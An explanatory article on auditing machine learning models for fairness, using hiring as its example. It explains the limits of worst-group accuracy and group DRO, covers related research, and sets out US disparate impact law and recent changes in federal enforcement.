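# Fairness audits of machine learning models: what they must cover beyond subgroup robustness metrics

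## What a fairness audit examines and what worst-group accuracy measures

A fairness audit is a structured examination of whether a machine learning model, and the decisions people make with it, treat people and groups fairly, reported so that others can judge the examination. Such models derive their rules from past examples, and employers, lenders, hospitals and public agencies use them to decide whom to interview, lend to, treat first or investigate. Developers often answer questions about a model's fairness by reporting its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group for which it is least accurate. Researchers adopted this measure mainly to catch image and text classifiers that relied on misleading cues, and its use in an audit depends a good deal on that history.

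### The table behind the figures

An employer might train a model on past job applications to sort new applicants into "advance" and "reject". Each past application has a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict and that testers later score it against. Here the label is a recruiter's verdict, "suitable" or "unsuitable". The employer presumably cares about who would do the job well, but a test against the label counts the model as correct when it repeats a recruiter's mistake.

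The model gives each new application a score between 0 and 1. The employer chooses a threshold, say 0.5, and advances everyone who scores at least that high. A lower threshold lets through more people, both suitable and unsuitable, so most of the rates below can change even if the model stays the same.

Suppose the employer tests the model on 1,000 applications that it kept out of training. Age is a protected attribute, meaning the law restricts unequal treatment based on it, so the employer splits the results at age 40. The numbers are invented.

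| | Under 40 | 40 or over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable, model advances | 360 | 48 | 408 |
| Suitable, model rejects | 40 | 32 | 72 |
| Unsuitable, model advances | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Unsuitable, model rejects | 360 | 108 | 468 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose label is positive: 50% of the younger applicants and 40% of the older ones. The selection rate is the share that the model advances, here 50% and 30%. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often gives the impact ratio, 0.60 for the older applicants. (A US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats anything below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact.)

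Accuracy, the share of predictions that match the label, is 90% for the younger group, 78% for the older group and 87.6% overall. The model advances 90% of suitable younger applicants but 60% of suitable older ones (the true positive rate), and it advances 10% of unsuitable applicants in both groups (the false positive rate). The difference in accuracy therefore comes entirely from suitable older applicants, 40% of whom the model rejects. Which of these gaps counts as unfair depends on the fairness criterion the auditor adopts.

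### Measuring a model, changing it and auditing it

Calculating those rates is measurement, which anyone with the predictions, the labels and the applicants' ages can do in an afternoon without changing the model. Changing the model is engineering, in which the developer collects other data, moves the threshold or rewrites the training objective, then measures again. An audit needs measurements and may lead to changes, but neither measuring a model nor changing it is itself an audit.

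Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. By independent, they mean that the assessors work separately from the engineers who built the system, though both may work for the same company. The target must be concrete and ideally linked to a system in real use. Their collection of 341 academic papers on auditing excludes work that examined fairness in the abstract or tested prototypes that the researchers had trained themselves. Even a high worst-group accuracy that a developer reports on a public benchmark would not meet this definition.

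Their account of the process has four stages. Auditors identify which harms to look for and who might suffer them, set the standard the system must meet, analyse its performance, and report the results to people who can act on them. The table above belongs only to the performance analysis. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, states that an audit does not end with a thorough performance analysis, and that an inadequate audit can lend credibility to a system that does not work. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a review of the field, also includes an organisation's procedures, records and activities in what an audit examines.

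When the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited several makers of AI recruitment tools, it examined more than accuracy, fairness and bias. It issued almost 300 recommendations, all of which the companies accepted at least in part. Some concerned how much personal information the tools collected and what candidates were told about its use. The outcomes report, *AI tools in recruitment* (ICO, 2024), covers accuracy, fairness and bias in one chapter, after others on data minimisation and on the use of personal information to train and test AI.

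### Who audits

Many audits take place entirely within the company that developed the model. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, gives the example of Amazon, which abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Internal teams have the best access and the best chance of getting a fault fixed, but they seldom publish, so outsiders cannot tell what they found or whether anyone acted on it.

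A company can also hire an auditor. The recruitment firm pymetrics paid academic researchers, who inspected its code and ran it on deliberately biased data. Critics objected when pymetrics marketed the result as a "third-party" audit, because the firm had funded the study and its employees had co-written it. HireVue, another screening company, hired a consultancy and drew criticism for misrepresenting the findings and requiring people to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the report.

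Outside auditors with no contract choose which systems to examine. In the best-known case, ProPublica journalists found that a score predicting whether defendants would reoffend wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, a gap in false positive rates. Regulators also conduct audits, sometimes with the organisation's consent, as the ICO did. According to *Algorithmic audit*, a paper by the DRCF (a forum of UK regulators), any of these audits may involve reading governance documents, testing outputs or inspecting a system's inner workings.

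Terms for types of auditor are not settled, so it helps to check who has a contract with whom. Birhane and colleagues class a hired firm as an *internal* auditor because it has a contract with the company under review, and they include the "independent auditors" of the EU's Digital Services Act in that class. Independent auditors are required only in some cases. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) cites New York City's rule for hiring tools and the EU's rule for the largest online platforms, while the EU AI Act mostly leaves producers and users of high-risk systems to regulate themselves.

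Being unable to see inside a model, a common complaint from outsiders, may matter less for fairness measurements than it seems. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers and had an automated auditor estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. They varied the number of test cases from 4 to 100, the auditor's computing capacity, and how many of the model's internal layers it could read. Test cases and computing capacity improved the estimates more than access to the internal layers did. This is plausible because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. However, the classifiers had five input features and synthetic data, so the result is only weak evidence about commercial hiring systems.

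### Worst-group accuracy and the waterbirds

For a model f and a set of groups G, the definition is short:

worst-group accuracy(f) = min over g in G of (correct predictions in g ÷ members of g)

Worst-group accuracy depends on the choice of G, the set of groups. The research that made the measure popular chose groups out of concern that models would rely on shortcuts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a set of photographs called Waterbirds by placing pictures of birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a network can score well by using the background. Of the 4,795 training photographs, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

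A network with standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy on new photographs but 60.0% in its worst group. The four groups combined a label (waterbird or landbird) with a background (water or land). A model that relies on the background fails in the two groups where the bird and background don't match, so worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the groups, reveals that reliance.

An auditor usually groups people by a protected attribute such as age (under 40, and 40 or over), regardless of label. The hiring model's worst-group accuracy is 78% when applicants are grouped by age, but 60% when they are grouped by both age and label, as in Waterbirds. The second figure is lower because suitable applicants aged 40 or over form their own group, and accuracy within that group is the true positive rate. Anyone given a worst-group accuracy as evidence therefore needs the list of groups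 to interpret it.

Research on fairness and robustness overlaps. Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue was gender; blond men made up 1,387 of 162,770 training images. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, went further and formed groups from protected attributes, mostly race and sex. They observe that the two fields are distinct but share two aims: small differences between groups and good performance in the worst group.

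### Training for the worst group

Measuring the worst group soon led to training for it. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make the average loss over all training examples as small as possible, the loss being a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Write L(g, θ) for the average loss in group g. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, has a different target:

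minimise over θ: max over g of L(g, θ)

The maximum can jump from one group to another during training, which makes it awkward to minimise directly. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a weight q(g), with no weight negative and all of them summing to 1, and solve an equivalent problem:

minimise over θ: max over q of Σ q(g) · L(g, θ)

The two agree because a weighted average can never exceed its largest term, and equals it when the worst group holds all the weight. Training then repeats these steps:

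1. Draw a training example, note its group and compute the loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they again sum to 1.
4. Adjust θ to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to its group's weight.

If two groups start with equal weight and have losses of 0.2 and 0.9, a step size of 0.1 moves their weights to about 0.48 and 0.52 after one example from each. Over thousands of rounds, the group with the higher loss gains most of the weight, until its loss falls towards that of the other group. The procedure adds less than 5% to running time. It needs a group label for every training example, but the finished model does not need group labels to make predictions.

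On its own, this often achieves little. A large neural network can fit its training data perfectly, in effect memorising even the 56 awkward waterbirds. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, and so is the maximum, which leaves the procedure nothing to correct. The failure appears only on new photographs. The remedy is strong regularization, which means any method that stops the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried a heavy penalty on large parameters (on Waterbirds, ten thousand times the usual setting) and, separately, stopping the training early. The worst-group accuracies on new images, in per cent, were as follows.

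| Regularization | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Heavy penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Regularization alone lowered worst-group accuracy. A regularized network cannot fit all the training data, and ordinary training leaves it fitting the smallest group poorly, because errors there hardly affect the average. Group DRO prevents this, and what the network learns about the small group carries over to new images. In most cases, average accuracy fell by one to three percentage points with group DRO.

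Those experiments had at least dozens of examples in the smallest group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and four other methods on nine versions of five image collections, most with only 800 training images, including just 8 in each minority group. Given correct group labels, group DRO raised the average of the group accuracies in all nine versions and worst-group accuracy in eight. The gains were mostly modest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 38.2% to 39.4% when the task was to recognize blond hair and gender was the cue, but from 9.2% to 53.9% in one version of a collection of tissue images from two hospitals. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better, especially one that generates extra images for the small groups.

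Two of their findings matter to anyone given a worst-group accuracy figure. Group labels are often missing, and the automatic tool they tried for supplying these labels failed completely when the cue was gender. Also, with only two validation images per minority group, each such group's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so the choice of the "best" model was partly luck. Their results probably understate how well group DRO works, because they applied it to networks that ordinary training had already biased instead of using it from the start.

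Applicant records are tabular data rather than images. Gardner and colleagues compared 17 kinds of model on eight tabular data sets, with more than 340,000 configurations. Ordinary ensembles of decision trees, trained only for average performance, matched or beat group DRO and methods designed for fairness on worst-group accuracy. An auditor should therefore not infer from high worst-group accuracy that the developer worked on fairness, or from the absence of a robustness method that worst-group accuracy will be low.

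### Why the measure appeals as a fairness test

Worst-group accuracy matters because average accuracy weights each group by its size, so a model can do very badly on a small group with little effect on the average. A model that misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land and nothing else would still be 98.8% accurate on the training set. Minorities in applicant pools are often small enough for the same problem to arise, and Sagawa and colleagues named equity as one of their motives, alongside misleading cues.

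Worst-group accuracy also gives priority to the worst-off group. A developer can close a gap between groups by levelling down, which makes the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Levelling down does not raise worst-group accuracy, which increases only if the model is right about more people in the worst-off group.

Worst-group accuracy also gives a kind of guarantee about overall accuracy when the mix of groups changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) describes it as performance under the most extreme such change, where everyone belongs to the worst group. If older people grew from a fifth of the hiring model's applicants to three fifths, its overall accuracy would fall from 87.6% to 82.8%, and no mix could take it below 78%. This holds only if each group stays as it was in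 the test. Jo and colleagues doubt that for small groups, whose few examples may represent them badly.

If a developer raises accuracy for older applicants from 78% to 85%, overall accuracy rises only from 87.6% to 89.0%. That is 14 more correct decisions among 200 older applicants, but accuracy alone does not show whether those 14 are suitable applicants whom the model now advances or unsuitable ones whom it now rejects.

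## What a rise in worst-group accuracy does not show

Suppose a developer replaces a hiring model and reports that worst-group accuracy has risen from 76% to 80%. The employer tested both models on the same 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Half of each group is qualified.

| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, model advances | 420 | 380 | 450 | 330 |
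| Qualified, model rejects | 80 | 120 | 50 | 170 |
| Unqualified, model advances | 100 | 120 | 150 | 30 |
| Unqualified, model rejects | 400 | 380 | 350 | 470 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| Selection rate | 52% | 50% | 60% | 36% |
| True positive rate | 84% | 76% | 90% | 66% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 24% | 30% | 6% |

The developer's report is true. The accuracy gap between the groups has also disappeared, and overall accuracy has risen from 79% to 80%. But the impact ratio has fallen from 0.96 to 0.60, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, and the gap in true positive rates has grown from 8 points to 24. For qualified applicants from group B, the chance of advancing has fallen from 76% under Model 1 to 66% under Model 2.

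Group B's accuracy rose because Model 2 advances 140 fewer of its members than Model 1 does. Of those 140, 90 are unqualified and 50 are qualified, so rejecting them all produces a net gain of 40 correct decisions, or four points of accuracy. In group A, Model 2 advances 80 more people, 50 of them unqualified.

Accuracy allows this because it merges two rates. If p is a group's base rate, then

accuracy = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate)

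If half of each group's members are actual positives, an accuracy of 80% means only that the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by 60 percentage points. One group could have a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 0%, which gives a selection rate of 30%. Another could have rates of 100% and 40%, which gives a selection rate of 70%. Both groups would have 80% accuracy, but the impact ratio between them would be 0.43.

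When fewer people are qualified, a model can have high worst-group accuracy despite an even larger gap between groups in the share of qualified people it identifies. If one applicant in ten is qualified in each group, a model that identifies every qualified person in group A and none in group B, and makes no other mistakes, is 100% accurate for A and 90% accurate for B, so its worst-group accuracy is 90%.

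As group B's share of applicants rises from zero to 100%, Model 2's accuracy stays at 80% while its overall selection rate falls from 60% to 36%. Under Model 1, accuracy falls from 82% to 76% and the selection rate barely changes. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) proves that demographic parity, meaning equal selection rates across groups, holds exactly when the overall selection rate stays constant as the mix of groups changes. Group DRO covers the same changes in mix but limits only the worst group's loss. A developer can therefore protect accuracy against a new mix of applicants while leaving selection rates as unequal as before.

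### Splitting the groups by label

Forming groups by label as well as attribute, as in Waterbirds, splits the applicants into four groups. Accuracy in each group of qualified applicants is again the true positive rate, and in each group of unqualified applicants it is one minus the false positive rate.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 84% | 90% |
| Group A, unqualified | 80% | 70% |
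| Group B, qualified | 76% | 66% |
| Group B, unqualified | 76% | 94% |
| Lowest | 76% | 66% |

Worst-group accuracy now falls by ten points on the same decisions for which it previously rose by four. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers define groups by attribute and label, by label alone, or by attribute alone, depending on the problem they have in mind.

The four-group version is directly linked to equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Suppose each of the four groups has accuracy at least w.

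1. Among qualified applicants, both true positive rates lie between w and 1, and two numbers in that interval differ by at most 1 − w.
2. Among unqualified applicants, one minus the false positive rate is at least w. Both false positive rates therefore lie between 0 and 1 − w, and they too differ by at most 1 − w.

The same argument works for any number of attribute groups. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for plain accuracy, in which any two groups' accuracies differ by at most one minus worst-group accuracy. The paper distinguishes fairness in this sense from disparate impact, which concerns decisions.

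Worst-group accuracy guarantees a limit on the gaps between groups, but the limit is loose. Model 1's worst-group accuracy of 76% allows gaps of up to 24 points, and its actual gaps are 8 and 4. Model 2's 66% allows gaps of up to 34 points, and both its gaps are 24. To guarantee gaps of no more than five points, a developer would need at least 95% accuracy in all four groups, which few hiring models are likely to reach. Small gaps don't guarantee high worst-group accuracy either, since tossing a coin for each applicant gives an expected gap of zero with only 50% accuracy in every group.

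### Unequal base rates

Even perfect predictions can produce very unequal selection rates. If 50% of group A and 20% of group B have a positive label, a model that makes no mistakes selects exactly those people. Its worst-group accuracy is 100% for any choice of groups, and it satisfies equalized odds. But its impact ratio is 20 ÷ 50, or 0.40.

Improving accuracy cannot raise that ratio, because accuracy is already perfect. To reach 0.8 without changing any decision in group A, the employer would have to advance 40% of group B, half of whom would have a negative label, and accuracy in B would drop to 80%. Alternatively, it could advance only 25% of group A, which would turn away half of A's qualified applicants and help nobody in B (levelling down). The employer therefore has to choose between fairness criteria, and worst-group accuracy favours criteria that follow the labels because it counts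 every departure from them as an error.

The four-group figure is more informative about selection when base rates are equal. If both groups have base rate p and all four accuracies are at least w, each group's selection rate lies between p × w and p + (1 − p)(1 − w). With p at 50% and w at 90%, that range is 45% to 55%, so the impact ratio cannot fall below about 0.82. With p at 20%, the range is 18% to 28%, and the ratio could be as low as 0.64. An auditor can calculate these bounds from the four-group figure and the base rates alone.

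Base rates come from the labels, and the labels may be faulty. If recruiters underrated group B in the past, some of the difference between 50% and 20% is their doing. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, connect the kind of fault in the data to the fairness measure that would detect its effects. Their starting point is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction with a different protected attribute. They consider three situations:

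- The attribute affects how people record the outcome but not the outcome itself. Counterfactual fairness then amounts to demographic parity.
- The attribute and the label both affect who gets into the data. It then amounts to equalized odds.
- The attribute and the other predictors both affect who gets into the data. It then amounts to calibration.

In the third situation, and in the second if the overall base rate is the same in the biased and unbiased data, the most accurate counterfactually fair model is also the most accurate model possible on unbiased data, so the same model is both fair and robust. Anthis and Veitch have no such simple result for faulty recording, which is the problem facing an employer with biased recruiters. All of this assumes that the attribute does not itself cause the true outcome, and that it makes sense to ask what would have happened to the same person with,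 say, a different race. Anthis and Veitch acknowledge that there is no agreement on whether that question makes sense.

### How often the measures agree in practice

Invented examples show that measures can diverge, but not how often they do so on real data. Gardner and colleagues made the first large attempt to find out in 2022, in the same experiments that compared decision trees with group DRO. They found strong agreement between closely related measures. The median correlation was 0.87 between overall and worst-group accuracy, 0.79 between the gap in selection rates and the gap in equalized odds, and 0.99 between two versions of a tail-risk measure, which averages the loss over the worst-predicted part of the data.

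They reported a "severe lack of correlation" for almost every pair of measures across these families of accuracy, fairness and robustness measures. When they selected models by tail risk instead of accuracy, worst-group accuracy dropped significantly for group DRO but only a little for ensembles of decision trees. An auditor should therefore ask which measure the developer used to choose among candidate models.

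The correlation of 0.87 suggests that worst-group accuracy often rises simply because the model has improved overall. However, the correlations cover whole grids of settings, including many that nobody would deploy, and they could be weaker among the few good candidates that a developer seriously considers.

Yang and colleagues later trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 collections of images, text and medical records. In some collections, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given class that are correct. This trade-off is serious in medical diagnosis, where better detection in a neglected group may come with many false alarms.

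They also found that the gains depended on what was wrong with the training data. Without group information, existing methods raised worst-group accuracy when the data contained a misleading cue or a rare label. They made little difference when people with a certain attribute were scarce, and did worse than ordinary training when those people were missing. A small minority in an applicant pool is more like the last two cases than like Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue, so success on Waterbirds is weak evidence that a method will help that minority.

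A common and apparently harmless remedy is to balance the training data so that the label and the protected attribute are no longer correlated. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) examines when this works. In one set of experiments, a network classified handwritten digits as small or large, with coloured noise at the top of the image as a misleading cue. In another, it classified Amazon reviews as helpful or not, with altered spellings as the cue. The paper also uses the CelebA blond-hair task, and it tests every model on data in which the cue and the label are uncorrelated.

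| Task and training data or method | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, unbalanced | 71.7% | 38.0% | 0.539 |
| Digits, balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% | 0.018 |
| Digits, balanced, with a second cue | 64.7% | 55.5% | 0.094 |
| Digits, balanced, colour depends on digit and cue together | 67.2% | 0.0% | 0.554 |
| Reviews, only the labels balanced | 55.8% | 9.2% | 0.542 |
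| Reviews, labels and cue balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% | 0.060 |
| Blond hair, unbalanced | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
| Blond hair, balanced | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
| Blond hair, unbalanced, with a fairness penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

Balancing achieved both fairness and robustness in the simplest digit task, where the digit determines the image and is only accidentally connected with the colour. It achieved neither when a second cue remained, or when the colour depended on the digit and the cue together. With the reviews, balancing partly succeeded. The equalized odds gap almost closed and accuracy held steady when the correlation changed, but the model had given up useful information. On data like its training data, it was 57.4% accurate, compared with 65.8% for the model trained with only the labels balanced.

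Schrouff and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of cause and effect. A digit determines what its image looks like, whereas a review's text determines its rating. When the content determines the label, as in the reviews, balancing creates a new association between the attribute and the legitimate content. A recruiter's verdict on an application is more like a rating than a digit, so an employer has reason to expect a similar problem. Adding a fairness penalty after balancing may make the results worse, as it did for the reviews.

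The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern from the two hiring models. The penalty pushed the network to make its predictions independent of gender among people with the same hair colour. It succeeded almost perfectly, with a gap of 0.001, but worst-group accuracy fell to 14.6%. The network probably missed most blond people of either gender, yet it would look excellent if a developer reported only the gap.

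### Why a low figure does not prove unfairness

Conversely, low accuracy in one group does not prove that the model is unfair to it. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even with unlimited, representative data, the best possible model generally performs differently across groups.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in both groups the best possible prediction is right 95% of the time for clear applications and 60% of the time for borderline ones. In group A, 80% of applications are clear, and in group B 40% are. The best possible model is then 88% accurate for A and 74% accurate for B, although it applies the same rule to everyone and no other model could do better for either group.

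As a remedy, Pfohl and colleagues propose reweighting the whole test population to match a group's mix of characteristics, then comparing performance in the reweighted population with performance in the group. In the example, giving group A's applications the same mix as group B's lowers A's accuracy to 74% and the gap disappears, so the difference in mix explains it.

The characteristics an auditor should match on depend on how the groups differ. If the groups differ only in their mix of features, matching on features is enough for a model that ignores group membership. If they differ only in base rate, and the features of qualified people look the same in both groups, the auditor should match on the label. In more complicated cases neither works, but matching on the model's score does if the model is the best possible for each group.

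Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census records, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in features between groups explained much of the difference in performance when the model predicted whether someone's income exceeded $50,000, but less when it predicted whether someone had public health insurance. For the insurance task, adding a person's group as an input improved predictions for nearly every group.

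A gap in accuracy can be explained and still be unacceptable. A bad model that ignores group membership can pass the feature-matching test as easily as a good one, because the test does not distinguish poor fit from real difficulty. Biased selection of the data can also invalidate the comparison. And group B's applications may be borderline because the questions on the employer's form reveal little about B's abilities, so better questions would raise the model's accuracy on B. I expect this last possibility to matter a good deal in hiring, but the census experiments do not test it.

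*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) shows that requiring equal error rates can increase overall error. If even the best possible model is wrong about 20% of group B, any model with equal error rates must be wrong about at least 20% of everyone, even if it could have been wrong about only 5% of group A. Than identifies two other sources of unequal error that do not require biased data. Small samples make rare groups harder to learn, and some models are too simple to capture one group's patterns. The formal result on small samples shows only that, in the worst case, the expected ratio between two groups' error rates is at least a quarter. This does not rule out equal error rates, which have a ratio of one.

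People's judgements of fairness also seem to depend on why accuracy differs between groups. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-prediction models for two racial groups. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they had no information about the groups, or when models trained separately on each group were equally accurate. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to rate a joint model as fairer if it kept that difference. The researchers recruited participants through a university engineering department, student residences and data science networks, so the result may not hold for patients or job applicants.

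### What the figure leaves out and what it establishes

Several things that matter to an audit can change while worst-group accuracy stays the same, even if the labels are sound:

- The position of the best-served group. A figure of 80% is compatible with 81% for everyone else, or with 99%.
- The identity of the worst-served group. As Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, points out, two audits can report the same minimum for different groups.
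- The meaning of the scores. A score of 0.7 could correspond to a 70% chance of being qualified in group A and an 85% chance in group B, with no effect on decisions at a threshold of 0.5. It would matter as soon as recruiters ranked people by score.
- The treatment of similar individuals. The model may advance one applicant and reject another with nearly the same record.
- The treatment of any group that the developer did not list.
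- What recruiters do with the model's recommendations.

With representative test data and enough people in each group, worst-group accuracy does establish a minimum accuracy for every listed group. This makes it a useful check on metrics that measure only the gaps between groups. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) observes that random or constant classifiers satisfy equalized odds perfectly, and reports that methods for closing gaps in image classifiers did so by lowering accuracy in all groups. It recommends worst-group accuracy for that reason. The true positive rate of the worst-served group is a poorer choice, because a developer can raise it by having the model predict "positive" more often.

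Tomar saw a similar loss in census data. Setting separate thresholds for each group to equalize odds lowered worst-group accuracy by 13.3 points, which a report on gaps alone would not have shown.

Worst-group accuracy is a weaker check when positive labels are rare. If 10% of applicants in each group are qualified, a model that rejects everyone is 90% accurate in every group defined by attribute alone. Splitting the groups by label as well reveals the problem, because the model's accuracy among qualified applicants is zero.

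## What laws and standards require to be tested

American discrimination law starts with selection rates, while the EU's AI Act requires developers to look for bias in their data and record accuracy for particular groups. None of the laws below mentions worst-group accuracy. A developer with only a worst-group accuracy figure could enter it as one item in its EU documentation, but would have very little evidence to present in an American court.

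### The three steps of a disparate impact case

A US employer can break discrimination law by treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. It can also break the law through disparate impact, where a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Disparate impact is the more natural claim when an employer uses a model, because the person suing does not have to prove that anyone intended the harm.

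The Supreme Court first accepted a disparate-impact claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and satisfactory scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate, and the company could not show that they predicted job performance. According to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, Congress in 1991 added disparate impact to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, and courts have recognised similar claims in housing and credit.

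A case under Title VII has three steps:

1. The plaintiff identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the parts of a selection process cannot be separated for analysis, the plaintiff may treat the whole process as one practice, which helps anyone challenging a model with hundreds of inputs.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
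3. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Model 2, the hiring model, is 80% accurate for both groups but selects 60% of group A and 36% of group B. If an employer deployed it and the groups differed by race, equal accuracy would not be a defense at the first step, where the court compares selection rates.

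At the second step, the employer has to show that the model's scores are related to the job. Accuracy measured against recruiters' decisions does not show this. If the label measured job performance well, accuracy in each group would be useful evidence, but the employer would still need more.

The third step could be the most awkward, because the developer has already built an alternative, Model 1, which is only one point less accurate overall and has a far higher impact ratio. A plaintiff who learned of it would ask why the employer gave it up. Employers can search for such alternatives before deployment, and a record of that search would help at this step.

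A separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, covers age. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under it in 2005, but an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule sets a threshold of 0.8 for the impact ratio. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Courts may consider the rule, but it does not bind them.

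The Guidelines allow exceptions to the four-fifths rule in both directions, so a ratio above 0.8 is not a safe harbour. A difference too small to violate the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. Suppose an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The impact ratio is 0.60, but selecting two more women would have closed the gap. If another employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, but chance would almost never produce so large a difference.

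The impact ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts passes or rejections. If a model passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92. But the model rejects 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so members of the second group are five times as likely to be rejected. This matters most for screening tools that pass nearly everyone.

The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but expressly exclude age and disability. An auditor who applies the 0.8 threshold to older applicants is therefore using a convention from a different area of law.

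Under the Guidelines, most employers should check at least once a year whether their selection process has an adverse impact on any group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the relevant workforce. If it does, the employer should normally change the procedure or validate it, for instance by showing a statistically significant relationship between scores and job performance. A procedure may also be unfair under the Guidelines if one group typically scores lower than another and a measure of job performance shows no corresponding difference. Checking this requires scores and job performance data for each group, which the minimum accuracy across groups does not provide.

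### Where the federal agencies stand

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which declared a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *Trump's Executive Order*, the order told the enforcement agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and pushed them to drop pending ones. It also pushed them to ask courts to lift settlements and injunctions the government had already won.

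The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, moved in September 2025 to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency later sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring. These are presumably the Uniform Guidelines, and rescinding them would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reports that the EEOC has also revoked its guidance on the use of arrest and conviction records. That guidance was directly relevant to screening tools that use such records as inputs.

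*US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the agency voted on 8 December 2026 to stop requiring tens of thousands of companies to report their workforce demographics. The requirement gave many employers a reason to keep demographic records, which auditors need to calculate impact ratios and accuracy by group. The reports themselves did not measure a model's effects, because they counted employees and not rejected applicants.

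Federal regulators have made a similar retreat in lending. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set out to remove it from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Federal Trade Commission followed in August 2026, as Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026) reported that month. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency said such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

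The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to remove its disparate impact regulations. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act permits disparate impact claims, so people could still bring them without the regulations. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act permits them, so lending claims are more vulnerable if regulations are removed.

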